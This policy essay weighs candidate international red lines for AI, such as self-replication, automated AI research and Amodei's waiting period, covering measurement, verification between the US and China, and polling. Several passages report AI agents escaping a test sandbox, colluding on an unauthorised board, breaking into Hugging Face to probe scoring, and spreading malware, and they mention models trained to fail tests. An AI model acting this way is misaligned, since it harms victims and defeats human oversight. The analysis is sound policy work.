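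The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested the skills needed for replication separately, using 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining a model's parameters, acquiring money and other resources, copying onto new computers and persisting there. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest versions of the tasks. This is a low bar, which a model clears by succeeding on about 7% of attempts. The models could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. Black and colleagues concluded that none of them yet posed a credible threat of autonomous replication.

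In December 2025 the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It found no model trying to replicate spontaneously, and thought an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

A score of 60% is a poor guide to whether a system could complete the whole chain. Suppose a system needs all four parts and succeeds at them 95%, 90%, 45% and 10% of the time. Its average is 60%, but it completes the chain about 4% of the time. A system that succeeds at each part 60% of the time has the same average but completes the chain about 13% of the time.

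### Was the line already behind us?

Some objections to the Fudan result are weak. The technology site BGR stressed that the models could not have copied themselves without the tools and prompts the researchers supplied. That is true, but developers now sell agents with such tools built in, and anyone can add them to an open model.

More importantly, the researchers gave the systems access to the machine and told them to copy themselves. Nobody tried to stop the copies, and the systems did not have to earn anything. Ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades under much harder conditions. Segerie, who wants a line on replication, has written that replication works "in principle" but that the systems of the time could not do it "at full scale on the internet".

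Whether the systems crossed the red line depends on the wording. Under the Beijing wording, a system must not be able to copy itself without human "approval and assistance". The Fudan systems had approval, in the form of an instruction, but no other help. They broke the rule if "and" is read strictly, but not if the instruction also counts as assistance. Under the Call's wording, they crossed the line if they could copy themselves without authorisation. The main experiment did not test this because the researchers told the systems to copy themselves.

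*Smokey, this is not 'Nam*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that debates about replication keep turning into disputes over what counts, when they should be about what has to change. World Economic Forum (2025) work on red lines notes that defamation also has grey areas and that its definition differs between countries. Courts still apply defamation law, but they have authority over both parties, and no court has that authority over the US and Chinese governments.

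The strict reading would also burden China more than the United States, although replication threatens both about equally. If a working copy on a borrowed machine counts as replication, governments would have to forbid open models that people have already downloaded many times, and China leads in open models. A definition that requires a system to escape from its developer would burden the United States more, because it would mainly restrict closed models, most of which are American.

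### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable unreleased model, with their safety filters switched off. The agents escaped from their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's thread on LessWrong. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for download.

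METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The case is a surprisingly weak example of replication when judged by its separate parts. OpenAI had started all 1,200 agents itself, and the disclosures describe a break-in but no copy of a model left running on somebody else's machines. The agents did get into computers without permission, but they paid for nothing, and nobody had yet tried to stop them. A government that had signed a ban on replication could truthfully say that OpenAI had not broken it. Yet most people would find this case more alarming than the Fudan experiments, in which obedient systems copied themselves on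 a laboratory computer and arguably did break such a ban.

The Beijing statement has a separate line on cyberattacks, but it covers only those that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, so people could dispute whether a given attack qualifies. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. One of the models published a malicious program that ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu news agency reported. A program that spreads is also different from a model that spreads, though the difference might not matter to a victim.

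Segerie concluded that such an event leads to regulation only if somebody uses it to push for rules, and that people should now write the red lines more precisely. The incident is a good argument for greater precision. It also suggests that a ban on copying alone would be too narrow, and that people were frightened by a group of agents acting outside anyone's control.

### Can governments simply choose a line?

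Soon after the Call's launch, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said there that none of its lines seemed very "red" to him, meaning bright and clear. In a longer comment in the same discussion, apparently also his because it takes up his earlier point, the writer went through the examples one by one. On replication, the writer said that models keep improving on the relevant tests and added, "I don't see any particular schelling threshold". On this view, a red line needs an identifiable event that sets off drastic action. To show how little the examples required, the writer made up bad red lines in the same style, such as a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a large share of the population.

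Segerie conceded that lines on what AI can do have a troublesome grey area, but argued that if no threshold stands out, governments should create one together. He said safety rules for nuclear plants and aircraft work this way. Regulators choose a figure such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and although they could have "added a zero or removed one", having a limit matters more than its exact value. He would leave the technical details to an expert body that updates them. He also defended leaving specific lines out of the Call, saying that naming one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project" and that his own team disagreed about the wording.

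Habryka seems right about the ability to replicate. If success on the British tests rose from 5% to 60% at a steady pace, moving a limit from 50% to 60% would give developers a little over four more months, and a rival would see no obvious break at either figure. A commenter on *Smokey, this is not 'Nam* adds that doing well on a test is very far from being dangerous enough to justify a red line. Habryka is less convincing about the act of replication, because the appearance of a running copy that nobody will answer for is an identifiable event, even if the abilities leading to it improve gradually.

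Segerie is right that arbitrary numbers can hold, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the 14-day rule for embryos did. But risk limits for reactors and aircraft can draw on a record of failures, which a limit on replication lacks. American regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to each reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. The world has roughly 400 reactors, so at that rate one would suffer such damage about every 25 years, and the accident record can show within a few decades whether the estimates were badly wrong. Aircraft engineers work out the risk of a catastrophic failure from how often individual parts have failed. Nobody has such a record for AI systems that escape, and the first escape might be the catastrophe the limit was meant to prevent.

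A nuclear regulator can close a plant and isn't competing with its owner. Two rival states would have to agree on the number and the test, then trust each other's results. So a created threshold looks feasible within one country, where a regulator could impose it, but much harder between two. Longterm Wiki reports that a METR analysis from November 2024 found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying at scale. But METR gave low priority to a specific test threshold for that danger and preferred to measure general autonomy, according to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, PulseAugur's automated summary of the same analysis.

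### What a rival could check from outside

A capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, can show that an ability is present much more easily than that it is absent. One clear success shows that a system can copy itself, but a failure might mean that it can't, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that its developer trained it to fail. The Fudan team and the two American companies reached opposite conclusions in the same few months, although nobody was trying to cheat.

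A treaty that forbids an ability requires proof that a system lacks it. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 attempts in a row without a success. Running that many tests is feasible, but a popular model handles millions of tasks, so even a success rate well below 1% could produce a copy. The result also applies only to the tools and instructions the testers used.

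The parties would also have to share the tests. If Washington gave Beijing its list of tasks, Chinese developers could train their models to fail at them, or use the list as a guide to building the forbidden ability. If Washington kept the tasks secret, Beijing would have no reason to accept an American verdict on a Chinese model. The Soviet and American scientists who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 faced a smaller problem, because nobody learns how to build a bigger bomb by measuring an explosion.

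As with perplexity, a government could test its rival's open models without asking. Fudan did roughly this with Meta's model, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat it. A government could also test a closed model through the service its developer sells to the public, but the safeguards on that version hide part of what the model can do. It could not test models that a company uses only internally, such as the strongest model in the Hugging Face break-in.

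An actual escape might be easier to detect than the ability to escape, because it leaves traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack had ended. If the agents had been Chinese and the victim American, Washington would have had evidence of an attack for four days without evidence of who or what had carried it out. It would probably have suspected human hackers working for Beijing, and Beijing would have denied it in good faith if its own laboratories had not yet noticed.

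## Automated AI research as the forbidden capability

A cap aimed at automated AI research would forbid training any model that can do the research behind better AI with little or no human help. Such a model might build a better system, which could then build a better one still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. A model that could only copy itself would not start it, because the copy would be no more capable than the original. In 2026, recursive self-improvement became a common reason for wanting limits on AI. Burnham's Manchester Compact responds to it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to prevent it.

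### How it would loosen the other limits

One argument for this target is that other limits would not last long without it. A fixed cap on training compute becomes looser as training methods improve, by about 3x a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If AI doubled the speed of research on those methods, two years of improvement would happen in one, and the cap would loosen by 9x a year. At five times the speed, it would loosen by 3^5, or 243x.

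| Speed of research on methods | Compute saving in a year | Time until a fixed cap is ten times too loose |
|---|---|---|
| As in recent years | 3x | 25 months |
| Doubled | 9x | 13 months |
| Five times as fast | 243x | 5 months |

Governments that met once a year to lower a cap could keep up with the first row and perhaps the second. The third row is probably an overestimate, because new methods need experiments, and faster researchers would soon have to wait for chips to run them. But even a doubling would leave negotiators only about a year to agree on each tenfold cut. A perplexity floor would hold up better, though a developer held at the floor could use thousands of AI agents to find gains that perplexity doesn't measure.

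### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sums up the first essay as three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

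The sequel outlines five principles for American legislation. Three concern checks on companies, and the other two are a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that mocks the plan but quotes it at length, gives the main details of the speed limit. Full recursive self-improvement would mean AI building the next model without human involvement, which Amodei calls "dangerous and ill-advised". He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. During that period, which an agency could extend, a company could not use a new frontier model for research on future ones.

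Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. It has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the delay and that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

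Nobody outside the company can confirm these dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. The blogger still believes something moved, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk provides a modest form of verification, but only for companies that sell shares to the public.

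### What a waiting period would buy

During the wait, research continues with the previous model. If each new model makes research 25% faster than the last one did, the laboratory spends a 60-day wait on work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days. Over ten such models, it would lose about four months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reach a figure similar to the example above with a much more detailed forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The match is partly luck, but the effect is small in both cases because the older AI model is only slightly worse. They also find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. In his September essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might give "an extra year or two".

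The 60-day wait would matter more if automated AI research sped up. A laboratory that finished a new model every 20 days would always be working with a model three generations old, and would progress at about half the possible speed. This slowdown is a better argument for the rule than the delay it would cause at today's pace.

The best-known precedent for slowing a race without ending it is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but let each side fit more warheads to each missile, and both did. A waiting period before new models may do research would leave a similar gap, because a company could still run far more copies of an older model. Satellites also could not monitor compliance, as they could with launchers.

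### Thresholds that are speeds

Companies had written thresholds for AI self-improvement before Amodei proposed a law. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous AI abilities, has two tests for its highest level, Critical. One is whether an AI agent does research better than human scientists. The other is whether a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The test in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

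OpenAI's second test and Anthropic's test both measure the speed of AI progress, because they address the danger that models will improve faster than people can learn to control them. Speed would remain a useful measure even for models very unlike today's, by which time a list of forbidden skills would be out of date. To measure it, evaluators need not only tests of the model but also a scale of progress, an earlier period for comparison, enough time to see that the change lasts, and an estimate of how much of it AI caused.

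Because a company needs time to confirm that it has crossed the line, it finds out late. If OpenAI reached five times the 2024 pace and took three months to be sure, it would already have made 15 months of progress at the old pace. At Anthropic's doubled pace, those three months would bring six months of progress.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a speedup of just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

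METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. By late October, Anthropic itself had warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

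The fullest outside measurement of this acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main results. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

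A threshold of 2 falls inside that interval, so the best available evidence doesn't show which side of it Anthropic is on. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. The pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI alone to have doubled it. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has crossed the line. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, were more sceptical. Hyperdimensional reports one objection, that Anthropic's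 spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments and for running AI agents.

### Measuring who does the work

Other measures cover the research itself. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi reproduces an extrapolation in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027.

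OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

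The estimated gains get smaller as the measures get closer to results. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, the typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Benchmark scores suggest a doubling. Surveys are the weakest evidence of the three. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

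Some research work is easier to automate than other work. The newsletter Noahpinion describes a long-running Anthropic experiment in which models now clearly beat people at speeding up AI training when both have the same limited time. The evidence is less clear on research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth trying. METR found that most of the speed-up from AI still came from helping people, though it saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

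### Between assistance and full automation

A line needs to stand out, and there are only a few places where this one could.

| Possible line | Why it might stand out | Where things stood in late 2026 | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI used in AI research | "None" is simple and absolute | Crossed years ago | Plenty, but too late to matter |
| AI leads half the research | Half is a natural fraction | 26% at Anthropic in August | Only what the company reports |
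| AI doubles the pace | Simplest ratio above 1 | Disputed at Anthropic | Little without internal data |
| No human takes part | "None" again, at the other end | Not reached, according to Amodei | Possibly nothing |

The most conspicuous points on the scale of how much AI research is automated are 0% and 100%. Nobody could now return to 0%, and by 100% it may be too late to respond. No point in between stands out, so moving from 26% to 27% crosses no more obvious a line than moving from 108 units to 109.

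Dean Ball writes about policy in Hyperdimensional, where he gives his own views rather than those of his employer, OpenAI. He wants laws and norms worldwide to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight. He distinguishes this from "weak recursion", in which a technology is a key input into its own production, as has long been the case in AI. He worries that fear of AI controlling its own development will lead governments to restrict weak recursion too. That is a reason to draw the line at full automation, where no human takes part.

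A company could nominally keep humans in control by employing one person to approve whatever the AI proposed. Ball asks for control "not just in name but in actual fact". A researcher who reads every proposal and one who clicks through them may leave almost identical records. Evaluators inside the laboratory could plant flawed proposals to see whether anyone caught them, but a foreign government couldn't.

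A waiting period is a brighter line than any of these because compliance depends on whether anyone used the new model to work on its successor before day 60, which is not a matter of degree. The exemption for safety work makes that line less clear. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research is about safety, and much research on making models follow instructions would also make them more useful.

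Rivals would see very little of each other's automated AI research. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a jump with Anthropic's Mythos. Agents that do research also run on the same kind of chips as agents that serve customers, so the two would look the same in satellite images.

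Inspectors would need inside access, which exposes what companies most want to hide. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The evidence that would show Beijing whether an American company was within the limit would therefore also help Chinese companies speed up.

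A joint team could inspect everything and report only yes or no, much as METR published its conclusions without most of its evidence. But its members would still go home knowing the roadmap. Evaluators have had trouble getting full access even within one country. thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have fallen short of their promise of employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

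### A shared danger and a private prize

The United States and China arguably have a shared interest here, because AI that its makers could not control would threaten both countries, whichever built it. American and Chinese leaders have both endorsed human control over some military decisions, and neither would want the other's laboratories to lose control of their models. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked for a way for companies and governments to slow or pause together. CFR quotes Anthropic's condition that several leading laboratories in several countries would have to agree.

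But the same ability could give a large advantage to whoever gets it first. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI doubles its pace while its rival's stays the same. After a year the lead is 18 months, measured at the rival's speed. If AI instead makes the leader five times as fast, the lead is 54 months. For the state in second place, this would be the permanent inferiority that Salib and Goldstein say Beijing won't accept. The leader has as strong a reason to keep going. Donald Trump said the dangers Amodei described in September "won't happen" and stressed keeping the American lead over China, according to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*.

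Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American companies waited 60 days, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 126 days is right, the wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead.

Companies face the same problem with one another. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rivals therefore can't rely on company thresholds as commitments, though the thresholds are useful as draft definitions for a treaty.

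Chinese observers also have reason to doubt the motives of the companies proposing limits. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June appeal came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Amodei's plan keeps export controls in place while asking Beijing to cooperate, which Chinese observers probably see as asking China to stay in second place.

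The wording of a waiting period could decide which country it favours. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to a new model that advances the frontier. If a treaty used that phrase to mean the world's frontier, the leading country would have to wait while the other could use each new model immediately until it caught up, so Washington would object. If every developer instead had to wait after beating its own previous best, both countries would slow down and the gap would remain, so Beijing would object. The drafters would also have to define "frontier", because a developer has to know on the day it finishes a model whether the wait has begun.

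## Defending a line in public

A government that signs a training cap has to persuade its own public to accept it. Years later, it may have to persuade the same people, and other governments, that its rival has broken the cap. A target that helps with the first task can be poorly suited to the second.

### What the polls asked

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by AP-NORC, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

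Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results from February, when Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it. The share saying "too quickly" was 63%, almost the same as in the other poll, but only 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said too slow. So the view that AI is advancing too quickly seems fairly firm, and some people who seem content with the pace may have no view, though the two polls were seven months apart.

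Party differences look less stable. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Different samples may explain some of the change, but Trump had also spoken out against slowing down between the two polls. Republican support for a cap may therefore depend a good deal on whether a Republican president proposes it.

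Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a treaty, a new regulator or just fewer chatbots in schools. A few polls come closer to measuring support for a cap. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

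Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, on the AI pause bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the American figures from Public First's poll for Politico. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) put several versions of the question to the same people. The table shows how much people's answers depend on the alternative offered.

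| Question | Sample | For the limit | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | 68% | 25% |
| Pause AI to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits? | Public First, 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | 48% | 31% |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | 63% | 17% |
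| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | Same poll | 21% | 66% |
| Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show control of it? | Same poll | 82% | 8% |

Support for the same ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no rules to safety standards. Those standards would have required companies to prevent their models from evading human control or helping to build biological weapons. A voter who feared losing control of AI could therefore choose standards that promised protection without a ban. The institute found the same pattern with local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative included safety rules.

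A training cap could be presented as a ban ("no training above this size") or as something closer to a safety standard ("no training above this size until the developer can show control"). The poll suggests that the second description would be much more popular. It is also closer to the 82% question, though that figure probably overstates support, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them and this one mentioned no drawbacks. The word "until" also lets people who want superintelligence eventually and people who never want it support the same cap, just as both groups signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

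Another flaw in the Data for Progress question is that it asked about two proposals at once, so some of the 68% may have wanted only the pause or only the ban.

Several of these polls come from organisations that take a position on AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes the AI Policy Institute as an advocate of "a more cautious path". The Future of Life Institute, which launched the Statement, also published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Two-thirds of its 2,000 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards, a condition that encourages agreement. CBS News has less of a stake in the result. Its *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most also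 wanted the United States to stay ahead of China.

### China in the question

Mentioning China changes people's answers about AI development less than politicians seem to assume. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development and 2 in 10 preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In AP-NORC's poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control.

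Europeans and Canadians gave similar answers. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the Politico poll, says that support for pausing AI ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Majorities in several of the six countries polled would accept falling behind others for a safer approach.

But in all these questions caution means losing ground, whereas a treaty would bind China too. The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll came closest to asking about such a treaty. In it, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, and 23% wanted it to build one as fast as possible. In the institute's 2026 poll, 55% favoured coordinating standards with allies. Neither question described a deal in which American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's data centres, which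 voters might like much less.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published poll seems to have compared the candidate targets. Pollsters have asked about superintelligence, pauses and off switches. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Pollsters do not appear to have asked about a FLOP limit, a perplexity floor, a ban on self-copying AI or a waiting period before a new model does AI research.

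A simple survey question about FLOP would tell us little. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Many respondents would likewise give an opinion on "10^25 FLOP" without knowing what it means.

A better design would describe the same treaty to everyone, with the same objection attached, and change only the target. Pollsters would assign people at random to one of five versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions near 50% support, they would need

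n ≈ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 392

people for each version, or about 1,960 in all, slightly fewer than AP-NORC interviewed. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many.

In existing polls, loss of control isn't clearly the harm that worries people most. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but people worried much more about other people using AI to do harm. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI escaping human control, they leaned towards economic disruption. A leader who defends a cap as protection against runaway AI would be addressing a real fear, but perhaps not his listeners' main one.

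### Leaving out "extinction"

According to Segerie, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines hesitated to mention human extinction and decided not to centre their message on it. He says the word would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about "losing meaningful human control", which he describes as the precursor to most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early signatories had told them that policymakers and the public found this wording more concrete.

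This is one campaigner's account, and nobody tested the campaign with different wording. But it fits AP-NORC's result on human control and strengthens the case for a plainer preamble to MIRI's draft treaty. Segerie also doubts that public opinion does much by itself. He notes that many people already tell pollsters they are against AI, and nothing seems to happen.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours expects that after a serious accident, politicians who know little about AI would have to justify their response to a frightened public. He guesses that informed groups would then rally around "ban superintelligence" because it is easy to explain. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a small example, in which Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face when he announced his bill.

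Even with public support, the president would have to submit a treaty to the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present would have to vote for it. The Democrats won 56 seats in November, by Wiblin's count, so if all 100 senators voted, at least 11 Republicans would have to join every Democrat.

### Audience costs

Voters may punish a leader who publicly promises to respond to a breach and then does nothing. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) sets out the argument. In his model, two states in a crisis each decide whether to attack, back down or wait, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. A private threat reveals little, because a bluffer can make one too. A public threat reveals more, because the punishment for backing down grows as the crisis goes on,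 so a leader who does not intend to fight is less likely to make the threat and keep repeating it. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly, since voters can remove a leader who backs down.

Historical cases are a poor test of how much the public punishes leaders for backing down, because leaders who expect severe punishment avoid it. Michael Tomz, in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), used a survey experiment with 1,127 American adults. Everyone read that one country had invaded another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back by force, but did nothing when the invasion continued. About a third of people disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the empty threat, a difference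 of 16 points. The gap grew if the president had escalated further before backing down.

Later work has made audience costs look smaller and easier to avoid. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) argued that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), presidents who said new information had changed their minds lost much less support. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) showed that part of the penalty Tomz measured was for making the threat at all, which doves in particular disliked.

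Chinese leaders also risk public disapproval when they fail to act on a threat. In survey experiments, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese citizens disapproved of inaction more when it followed an explicit threat of force, but approved of vague tough talk even when no action followed.

Voters can punish a leader for ignoring a breach only if they believe it happened. Suppose a president who ignored a breach would lose 16 points of approval if all voters believed it happened, and proportionally fewer if only some did, while responding would lose him 10 points, perhaps because trade sanctions raise prices. He then loses less by responding only if more than 10/16 of voters, or 62.5%, are convinced. A rival can therefore remove this incentive to respond by keeping about two in five voters in doubt.

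### The Syrian red line

On 20 August 2012, during Syria's civil war, a reporter asked Barack Obama about the country's chemical weapons. Obama said that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his "calculus". He addressed the warning to the Syrian government and to "other players on the ground". Moving the weapons would apparently have been enough to cross the line, but he didn't say how many weapons it would take or what he would do.

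The first reported uses were small, and the phrase "a whole bunch" had left unclear whether small uses crossed the line. Schelling's "no gas" rule would have clearly covered them. In April 2013 the White House told senators that intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, but it wanted firmer facts before acting. In June it expressed high confidence, estimated that 100 to 150 people had died, and promised the rebels more help.

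On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government published a summary of its evidence nine days later. Satellites had detected rocket launches from government-held territory about 90 minutes before the first reports of a chemical attack appeared online. Analysts had also studied about a hundred videos and intercepted the communications of Syrian officials, though the summary did not reproduce them. Even close allies published very different death tolls. The American summary gave 1,429, while British intelligence gave at least 350.

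UN inspectors confirmed in September that rockets had delivered sarin, but they had been asked only to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not who had done so. Vladimir Putin could therefore write in *The New York Times* that nobody doubted the use of gas and that the rebels were probably responsible.

By then Britain's House of Commons had voted 285 to 272 against military action, with many members recalling the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Obama said he had decided to strike but would ask Congress first. A CNN poll in early September found that about 8 in 10 Americans thought the Syrian government had probably used chemical weapons on its own people, but nearly 6 in 10 didn't want Congress to authorise a strike. In the calculation above, enough voters were convinced that the line had been crossed, but responding had greater drawbacks than backing down, so better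 evidence would have changed little.

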